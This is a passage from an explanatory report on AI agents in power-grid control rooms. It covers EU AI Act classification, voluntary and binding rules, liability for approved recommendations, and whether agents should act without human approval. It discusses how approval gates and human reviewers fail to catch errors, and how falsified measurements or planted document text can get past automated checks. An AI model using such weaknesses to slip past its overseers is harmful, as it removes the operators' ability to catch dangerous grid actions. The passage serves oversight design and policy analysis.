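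The link does not stop false measurements, which travel in the permitted direction, or planted text in documents. It also prevents the agent from requesting missing or extra readings, so the agents in Xia's trial could not have checked the smart meters through it. The company can put the independent gate on the equipment side, where the gate can request its own readings, and have the dispatcher enter the agent's proposals there by hand. Manual entry takes time and can introduce typing errors, so the gate should display the command and its predicted effect again before the dispatcher releases it.

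## What laws and official guidance require, and who is responsible

So far, few binding rules limit what an AI system may do in a control room. The most detailed are in the EU's AI Act and do not apply until December 2027. Most official advice about AI in operational technology is voluntary. If an approved AI recommendation causes harm in the meantime, courts and regulators will mainly apply older rules about companies, employees and products.

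| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk systems in infrastructure | Yes | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| European Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk | No | Draft of May 2026 |
| Principles for AI in OT, from nine government agencies | No | December 2025 |
| North American reliability standards | Yes, but not specific to AI | In force |
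| NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations | No | November 2024 |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Yes | 2025 |
| New York's order to utilities | Yes | Reports due by mid-November 2026 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

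These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed, so further delays to the standards would not move it.

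A high-risk system already in use on that date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. A privately owned utility that installs an agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for years. But the supplier may replace the agent's underlying language model several times in that period, and it is unclear which replacement would count as a significant change.

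Point 2 does not mention railways or airspace. The Act covers AI in trains and aircraft mainly through its provisions on products that EU safety law already regulates. For many of these products, such as lifts, the Act's own duties apply from 2 August 2028. For rail and civil aviation, the Act leaves most requirements to each sector's law, because those sectors already have their own approval systems. When the Commission writes rules under the civil aviation regulation, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, as the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains.

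EASA's AI levels are still guidance. In November 2025 the agency formally proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which would give companies a recognised way to show that their systems meet aviation law.

### Is a recommend-only tool a safety component?

The Act originally defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property (quoted by RTR, the Austrian regulator). The second part of this definition could cover almost any tool a dispatcher relies on.

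The Digital Omnibus narrowed the term. Under its recitals, an AI system has a safety function if its provider, normally the vendor, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system intended only to assist users, improve performance or automate work has no safety function. The agent in the overloaded-line case could therefore be high-risk if the vendor sells it "to prevent line failures" but not if the vendor sells the same software "to assist dispatchers".

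A utility can't rely on a tool's label if it uses the tool for another purpose. *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), by the compliance software vendor Modulos, points out that anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A utility that buys a planning assistant and connects it to breakers might take on those duties.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) add another condition, treating a system as high-risk under point 2 only if a national government has designated the company using it as a "critical entity". Two neighbouring utilities could then use the same agent, with only one subject to the high-risk duties. Modulos argues that this condition goes beyond the wording of the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. *Draft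 high risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the draft, comes closest to addressing recommend-only tools:

| What the AI system does | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
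| Analyses traffic flow without triggering changes | No | It only provides insights |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdown procedures | Yes | No separate reason given |
| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator decides what to do |
| Forecasts imbalances on the grid | No | It has no direct link to harm, although an error could affect grid stability |

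In the two road examples, the classification depends on whether the AI system can change equipment, much like the test for a recommend-only role. The electricity examples do not follow this pattern, because the anomaly detector is high-risk even though it only supports decisions. The Commission classifies a second anomaly detector, whose findings a human operator checks, as not high-risk. The main difference seems to be that the first supports decisions on critical functions. The agent in the overloaded-line case resembles both, because it leaves the choice to the dispatcher but advises her on overloads and on disconnecting customers. Its recommend-only role therefore does not guarantee that it falls outside the high-risk category.

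The draft is also inconsistent about whether a system must be necessary to count as a safety component. It counts a detector of heavy loads on weak bridges as one, even though it notes that, as with an emergency button, staff can manage the bridge without it. But it excludes the traffic analysis tool partly because traffic systems can work without it.

The Commission justifies excluding the outage warning by pointing out that a false warning does not itself cause an outage. However, a dispatcher could cause one by opening a breaker in response. The argument also does not cover warnings that the system fails to give. The Commission assumes that other safeguards exist, which is reasonable as long as the control room still has a conventional alarm list and people still read it.

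According to Modulos, the draft treats linked systems as a whole if they serve a high-risk purpose together, and it specifically mentions agentic AI. A vendor therefore can't avoid the high-risk category by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. For example, a demand forecast and the dispatch software that acts on it could count as one system, although the draft allows for parts that are genuinely separate.

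Until a court or the final guidelines settle these questions, a utility may do some unnecessary paperwork if it treats its agent as high-risk, but it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if it wrongly treats the agent as ordinary software.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to:

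- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

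These rules do not require a person to approve each action beforehand. An agent that shifts generation by itself could comply if the dispatcher can monitor, override and stop it. Because the grid has to keep running, the stop button must hand control to a working fallback.

The provision on automation bias may have little effect if companies comply only by warning operators. In the experiment with dark and light cells, a warning at first barely helped participants. But Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator has grounds to ask for evidence, such as how many planted errors the operators caught.

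### The December 2025 principles

The voluntary principles that CISA published with eight other agencies cover machine learning, language models and AI agents in OT.

The agencies distinguish passive AI systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence control. A company can review a passive system's recommendations through its existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies advise companies to limit how much active systems control without a human in the loop. If an AI system updates control logic, the company should add points where a person has to step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold.

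The warning against using language models to make safety decisions is harder to apply. "Safety" in the document means physical safety, but the agencies do not define a safety decision. Opening breaker 27 could be one, since a mistake would cut off a town. An agent that only proposes the switching does not make the decision, because the dispatcher does. But the agencies gave the warning because language models can invent plausible answers and mislead operators, and that reason also applies to proposals.

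According to the agencies' document, language models typically run on a company's business network, possibly with data exported from operational technology (OT), while predictive models run closer to the equipment. A language-model agent in a control room is therefore not the typical use the agencies describe. They advise companies to send data out to the AI system rather than give it permanent access to the control network. They also ask for a fallback and advise companies to consider first whether an established technology would do the job.

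Following international AI standards would not fill the gaps in this advice, because the agencies say those standards are mostly written for office computing.

### Rules in North America

NERC's reliability standards are binding but contain no separate limits for AI. They require companies to staff real-time control positions with certified operators. An AI agent cannot be certified, so it cannot fill these positions. The requirement does not stop companies from letting software send commands, as automatic schemes already do.

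NERC's white paper of November 2024 examines AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but it does not create duties that NERC can enforce. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, the paper starts from the growing complexity of the grid and the rapid growth in AI products.

Montana's Right to Compute Act mainly protects people's right to own and use computing equipment, but it also requires companies whose critical infrastructure is wholly or partly controlled by an AI system to have a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's, but companies may write it after the system is in use. This is the only duty the Act places on them. As introduced, the bill would have required them to be able to switch off the AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable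 time, but legislators removed that requirement.

New York is gathering information before it sets any limits. On 17 September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission's definition of AI covers predictions and recommendations as well as decisions, so utilities must list recommend-only agents too. The commission will compare the policies with common frameworks for managing AI. Its concerns include invented answers, configuration errors and cyberattacks.

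### Who is responsible for an approved recommendation

Suppose the dispatcher approves opening breaker 27 on the agent's advice. The company's records show that the town's other line is in service, but a maintenance crew has switched it off. The town loses power, and a resident is injured when a lift stops.

The utility is most likely to be held responsible. It chose the agent, kept the records and decided how many people would be on shift. Reliability regulators penalize companies, and employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. The dispatcher's approval does not transfer the utility's duties to her.

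Customers may still find it hard to win compensation. In many US states, a utility is liable for a power cut only if it was grossly negligent, which means it showed far less care than in a case of ordinary negligence. A New York grocery chain sued Consolidated Edison over the 1977 blackout. The regional power pool had repeatedly urged the company's operator to disconnect some customers, but he did not do so in time, and the whole city lost power. A jury found the company grossly negligent, and New York's highest court upheld the verdict in 1981.

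In that case, a person did not follow good advice. A utility could face a similar claim if its dispatcher refused a correct recommendation, and the agent's log would show what she had refused. Fear of such claims could lead a company to press its operators to accept the agent's advice, which would make their approval less useful as a check.

**The vendor** may be liable under its contract or product liability law if the agent misread the records or an update introduced the error. The EU's new product liability directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured resident would have to prove that the agent was defective and caused the injury, but not that the vendor was careless. The directive does not cover property used only for professional purposes, so the utility would have to rely on its contract to recover the cost of a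 damaged transformer. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

If the agent correctly used a wrong record from the utility, the vendor has a good defence. The contract may also limit how much the vendor has to pay. CISA and its partners advise companies to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose the AI features in their products. They also want vendors to notify customers when they discover that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate actions. A notification clause would help show whether the vendor knew about a fault before the accident.

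**The dispatcher** could lose her job or, in a serious case, face prosecution. Her share of the blame should depend on what she could have known. She had the information to refuse if the maintenance crew had called her ten minutes earlier and she forgot. But if nobody had called and every screen showed the other line in service, a careful dispatcher would probably have approved the action too.

### Whether approval shifts the blame

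Critics argue that requiring approval can protect the company and vendor more than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the nearest human operator a "moral crumple zone" when that person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A dispatcher who has 30 seconds for each proposal and no independent data is unlikely to find an error, but the log will still record that she approved it.

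In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators also criticised Uber for assessing risks weakly and supervising its safety drivers poorly, and found that it had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had a chance to prevent the crash and deserved some of the blame, but only she received a criminal penalty, even though Uber had designed a job that required hours of watching a car that rarely needed help.

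Courts sometimes convict people other than the person at the controls. In 2007 a Swiss court found four employees of the air traffic company responsible for the Überlingen collision guilty of negligent homicide. Three of them were managers. The court did not try the controller on duty that night, because a man who had lost his family in the collision had murdered him in 2004.

A better remedy than abolishing approval is to make the dispatcher responsible only for what she could reasonably have judged. Without approval, the company could instead blame the engineer who configured the agent or the supervisor on shift. EU aviation law has a principle of this kind, called "just culture", which protects front-line staff from punishment for decisions that match their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations. The protection applies mainly to treatment by employers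 and does not rule out prosecution.

A grid company could adopt the same principle before it installs an agent. Its policy would have to cover refusals as well as approvals, or dispatchers would learn that agreeing with the agent is safer for their careers. Besides the approval itself, the log should record what was on the dispatcher's screen, how old the data were, how many other proposals were waiting and how long she had to decide. In its guidance, CISA also asks companies to record an AI system's actions under its own identity, separate from any person's, so that investigators can tell which steps the agent took. With such a log, the company could not easily claim that the dispatcher had carefully reviewed a proposal if she had 20 seconds to read it and 11 more in the queue.

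## Whether an AI agent should ever act without approval

The EU AI Act lets a high-risk system act without approval if people can monitor, override and stop it. Most other official advice is voluntary, so grid companies have to decide whether an agent should ever act alone. People who work on the question hold three main positions.

### Three positions

**AI should stay advisory.** GridMind is a group of AI agents that analyse the grid and answer questions in ordinary language. Kibaek Kim, a mathematician at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, describes it as "a reasoning partner for grid operators". Meng and colleagues say more firmly that agents in power-system research should not make decisions about operating the grid, and should gain autonomy only when people can review the evidence and control the agents' tools.

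**AI may act within tested bounds.** *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025), by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, proposes matching an AI system's freedom to the harm it could do. Software that writes outage messages to customers could run by itself, but a person should supervise software that controls a transmission breaker. Al-Refai and colleagues suggest graded certification, as in aviation. Developers would define the conditions an agent is built for, and the agent would have to detect when it has left them and switch to a safe fallback.

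Tom Alrich, who writes a blog on grid cybersecurity, argues in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the high-voltage grid. He accepts a risky technology if users can assess the risk beforehand and the supplier can fix serious faults. He thinks language models meet neither condition because nobody can read their internal workings. A supplier can block one bad behaviour but can't be sure that it won't return in a slightly different form. An older expert system, built from written if-then rules, would meet both conditions because people can read the rules.

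Alrich's rule is stricter than the recommend-only test, since it would stop an agent from running the alarm system, but even he does not object to a language model advising an authorised person who then decides. He sees little danger in the advice unless staff follow it blindly, and thinks that staff who did so would be a much bigger problem for the industry. In the experiment with pilots, however, six of eight professionals followed a poor recommendation without asking about traffic, which suggests that the danger is more ordinary than he thinks.

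Alrich also writes that "the grid needs 100% certainty", which no part of the grid provides. Relays sometimes trip needlessly, dispatchers make mistakes, and the N-1 rule exists because components fail. His point about repairs is harder to answer, because engineers who can't establish why an agent failed can't tell whether an update has removed the cause.

### The case for staying advisory

The argument for requiring approval every time has four premises, and each has an objection.

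1. *An agent's errors can be severe and irreversible.* A wrong switching action can black out a town, and restoring the power does not undo an injury. But this is true of only some actions. A dispatcher can reverse an unnecessary shift of generation for the price of some fuel, so the premise supports approval for breakers and disconnections more than for small adjustments.
2. *Nobody has tested the agent in rare states of the grid.* Most dispatchers have never seen those states either. A person can reason from a general understanding of the grid, but Bainbridge's argument implies that this ability fades in people who mostly supervise.
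3. *A person adds an independent check.* Stewart and colleagues mention a woman who climbed onto an energised transformer, which forced operators to cut the power quickly. Grid meters would not normally reveal such a thing, but a telephone call would. On most proposals, however, the dispatcher has no such call and looks at the same state estimate as the agent.
4. *The delay is affordable.* It often is, but not when proposals arrive faster than people can read them, or when only minutes remain, as in Texas in 2021.

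An agent may make severe errors or face conditions it was never tested in, and both risks are reasons to distrust its advice as well as its actions. Requiring approval reduces the danger only if the person approving can catch the agent's mistakes. If they can't, those risks are a reason to remove the agent.

### The case for bounded action

Supporters of bounded action can also rely on four premises:

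1. Some decisions are too fast or too numerous for people.
2. Software can check each action.
3. Restricting an agent to reversible actions limits the harm.
4. Waiting also has victims.

Relays and other conventional equipment already handle most of the decisions that are too fast for people. The first premise is more convincing for decisions that would each take a person a minute but arrive dozens at a time.

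Automated checks depend on their data and their model of the grid, as the false-data attacks in Xia's experiment showed. They also can't detect what the agent leaves out.

Actions that are harmless one at a time may do damage together. The operational risks of AI that Stewart and colleagues list include synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage. If 20 agents each respond to a fall in frequency by raising output by 50 MW, each change is small and reversible, but together they add 1,000 MW. Limits on each agent don't prevent this unless someone also limits the total.

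Waiting for approval can harm people, and so can acting on a false alarm. California's utilities sometimes cut power during high wind and drought to keep their lines from starting wildfires. This protects lives but leaves customers without electricity. Stewart and colleagues would design an AI system's objectives and risk thresholds to put safety before supply. The system would still have to judge whether the day's wind is dangerous enough to justify a shutoff. A company can also shorten the wait without letting an AI system act unapproved, such as by adding staff, approving whole plans or installing a remedial action scheme.

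### Which uses carry the most risk

Stewart and colleagues ranked uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do. They considered ten kinds of attack on AI systems, including false inputs and corrupted training data, and judged the results by criteria such as the size and length of an outage, danger to people, damage to equipment and cost. They also ranked the uses by the harm of going without AI.

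| Use | Harm if the AI fails or is attacked | Harm of going without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which equipment needs maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Controlling the grid autonomously in real time | Highest | Moderate |

The row on faults combines "fault location" from the first ranking with "fault detection" from the second. On these rankings, a company loses most by going without AI for finding faults, and an AI system can help there without acting alone, by telling a repair crew where to look. Autonomous control can do the most harm, but going without it ranks as only a moderate loss.

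The rankings are expert judgements, not estimates of how likely each failure is. Stewart and colleagues warn that the same use could rank differently in another company, depending on how much other systems rely on it. They also expect the harm of going without AI to grow as the grid becomes too complex for people to follow in real time.

### Earning more authority

A company could give an agent more authority in stages. CISA recommends starting on purpose-built test systems, moving to realistic systems that include real hardware but control nothing in service, and only then testing on live operations. Stewart and colleagues propose that the agent then run in "shadow mode" for some months, making choices in parallel with the operators. Next, it would recommend actions for people to approve. Finally, it could carry out specific functions by itself if it had met clear criteria, such as being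 correct 99% of the time.

In shadow mode, operators should not see the agent's choices, because their own decisions would then no longer be an independent standard of comparison. Disagreement does not prove that the agent is wrong, since operators sometimes disagree with their own earlier decisions, as the air traffic controllers did. The agent and the operator can also agree and both be wrong, for example when a bad reading misleads them. The company could replay each disagreement in a network model and ask experts to judge the two choices without knowing which came from the agent. But nobody can observe what would have happened on the real grid if the operator had chosen differently.

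An agent that takes 50 actions a day and is right 99% of the time makes a mistake every other day on average. That error rate may be acceptable for sorting maintenance reports but not for opening breakers.

To show that mistakes are much rarer, a company needs a very long trial. The calculation is the one applied earlier to the clean runs on the Greek grid model. If *n* independent actions produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* satisfies:

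(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 600 days |

Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a failure every 200 days on average. A single failure during the trial raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 47,000 trials, or 950 days, to rule out that rate. If the supplier replaces the language model during that time, the earlier results apply to a different agent. The count should arguably restart after any repair that engineers can't fully explain, so Alrich's complaint matters in practice.

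The actions are also not independent. Fifty decisions made on the same day rely on the same weather and breaker positions, and perhaps on the same faulty meter. In the extreme case, where all the decisions in a day are right or wrong together, 600 days without a failure count as only 600 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.5%, or one bad day in 200.

### Ordinary days and simulated emergencies

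Suppose one action in 1,000 takes place during an emergency. A trial with 30,000 actions and no failures would include about 30 of these, and 30 successes give an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate in emergencies. An agent that failed in one emergency action out of 20 would have about a 21% chance of completing all 30 without a failure. Those 30 actions might also all come from two storms, in which case the company would learn little about how the agent handles a cyberattack or a heatwave.

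More ordinary days would barely help. At this rate, the trial would have to run for about 3 million actions, or 160 years at 50 a day, to include the 3,000 emergencies the company needs to observe.

A company can use a simulator to create emergencies on demand, including replays of past blackouts and combinations of line failures that have never occurred. It can also let the agent carry out its own choices and observe the results, which is impossible in shadow mode. A failure in a realistic simulation is strong evidence that the agent isn't ready.

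Success in a simulator is weaker evidence. The failure rate depends on which disturbances the designers include, and Stewart and colleagues note that simulated data often leave out unusual cases that researchers didn't think of. They put the combined inaccuracy of simulations at around 10%. In the overloaded-line case, the network model predicts that opening breaker 27 would leave 480 MW on line B. If the real flow were 10% higher, it would be 528 MW, above the 500 MW limit.

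A simulation can also fail to test for the relevant problem. Power-flow software calculates the steady flows and voltages for a given state of the grid. Meng and colleagues point out that it can't show whether the grid will recover after a disturbance, which requires a separate study of how the grid changes from moment to moment. An action that keeps every line within its limits but makes the generators fall out of step could therefore pass thousands of power-flow tests.

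Live trials test the agent on real data, including errors in the records, while simulators test it in rare conditions. A company can check the simulator's network model by comparing its predictions with what happens after each real switching action. If the predictions are poor on ordinary days, the company has little reason to trust its simulated emergencies.

### What happens when many operators use AI

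A company might test its own agent thoroughly and still not know how the grid will behave when other companies use agents too. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a mathematical game. The study is a working paper from RAND, a US research organisation, and has not been formally peer reviewed.

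The "operators" in the game are not control-room staff. Some run generators and choose how much power to produce. The others are load aggregators, which supply groups of customers and choose how much demand to take on. The game measures overall welfare as:

benefit from consumption − cost of generation − *λ* × mismatch between supply and demand,

where *λ* is a large penalty. At each step, the software picks one operator at random to change its choice, unless a simulated network failure has cut that operator off. The operator chooses each available action with a probability proportional to exp(*Tu*), where *u* is the action's payoff to that operator. A higher *T* makes the best action more likely, but poor actions always keep some chance.

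Tapia and colleagues represented AI by changing one of four abilities at a time:

- AI-enabled operators could consider every possible action, while the others considered only actions close to their current one.
- They got more turns.
- They were half as likely to lose their network connection.
- They had a higher *T*, so they picked the best action more often.

For each ability, the researchers gave AI to between one and twelve operators of each type. They ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps.

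Only the wider choice of actions caused the decline. With few AI-enabled operators, welfare rose to about −15,000, close to the best possible value of zero. As their number grew, more runs fell towards a much worse state. In the researchers' version of the original game, welfare in that state was about −4.5 million, and no run recovered from it. The working paper is inconsistent about whether the system was still stable with six AI-enabled operators of each type, so it does not establish a clear threshold.

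An operator with a wide choice of actions occasionally picks a very bad one and changes its output or demand by a large amount. Operators limited to small changes can't fully compensate, and the next operator with a wide choice may make things worse. When the researchers limited everyone to small changes, the system stayed stable, but welfare was lower, at about −970,000.

RAND says in a popular summary that operators without AI struggled to respond to the unexpected moves of operators with it. The working paper, however, describes the operators without AI as useful because they made small changes, which steadied the system and made their own mistakes easy to correct.

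The game contains no language model and cannot represent an overloaded line or a cascading failure. Its results depend on the assumption that AI-enabled operators sometimes choose bad actions from a wide range. Tapia and colleagues also could not fully reproduce the earlier study they took the game from. Their version had a high-welfare state that the original did not report, and the decline they describe is a fall from that state.

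The researchers recommend having humans oversee AI or keeping it in less critical positions, but the game did not test oversight because it has no approval step. It lends more support to limiting the size of each action, as supporters of bounded action propose. Such limits can also reduce performance, since the stable system performed worse than one with a few unrestricted operators. RAND's summary suggests that regulators set up test environments and require power companies to report their uses of AI. Reporting would at least make it possible to count the agents acting on the same grid.

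### Where the positions part

The disagreement between the advisory and bounded positions comes down to whether approval prevents more harm than it causes. Let *p* be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, *g* the share of those that the gate blocks, and *d* the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer catches. If each wrong action does harm *H*, and approving a proposal causes average harm *c* through delay and mistaken refusals, approval is worthwhile when

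*p*(1 − *g*)*dH* > *c*.

Suppose 2% of proposals are wrong, the gate blocks 90% of those, and the dispatcher catches 40% of the wrong ones that get through. She then stops one wrong action in every 1,250 proposals. Requiring approval is worthwhile if a wrong action does more than 1,250 times the harm of an average approval. Disconnecting a town by mistake might well do that much harm, but an unnecessary 10 MW shift of generation probably would not.

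The reviewer's *d* is the share of errors she catches among those that got past the gate. If she looks at the same state estimate and network model as the gate, she will tend to miss the same errors. With *d* at 5%, she would stop one wrong action per 10,000 proposals. Giving her a separate meter reading or a call from a maintenance crew could raise *d* far more than asking her to concentrate. Planted test errors can be used to measure *d*, provided that they include errors the gate would miss.

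The case for bounded action depends partly on how good the network model is. If the gate blocks 99% of errors, a dispatcher who catches 40% of the rest stops only one in 12,500 proposals, and the case becomes much stronger. But the gate may block far fewer errors when a record is wrong or someone falsifies the measurements than it does on ordinary data. Supporters of an advisory role can reasonably doubt any estimate of *g*, the gate's success rate, that comes from the same model the gate uses. Alrich would also doubt the figure for *p*, the agent's error rate, because past error rates may not hold in an unfamiliar situation.

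**How harmful is delay?** The harm *c* depends on the action and the time. In the overloaded-line case, a minute's delay at 18:02 does almost no harm, but at 18:05 it leaves too little time to complete a full generation shift before the deadline. Drills can measure how long approvals take when many proposals arrive at once. A company might then decide to require approval for an action on a quiet afternoon but not in a storm, or the reverse if the storm has also made its measurements unreliable.
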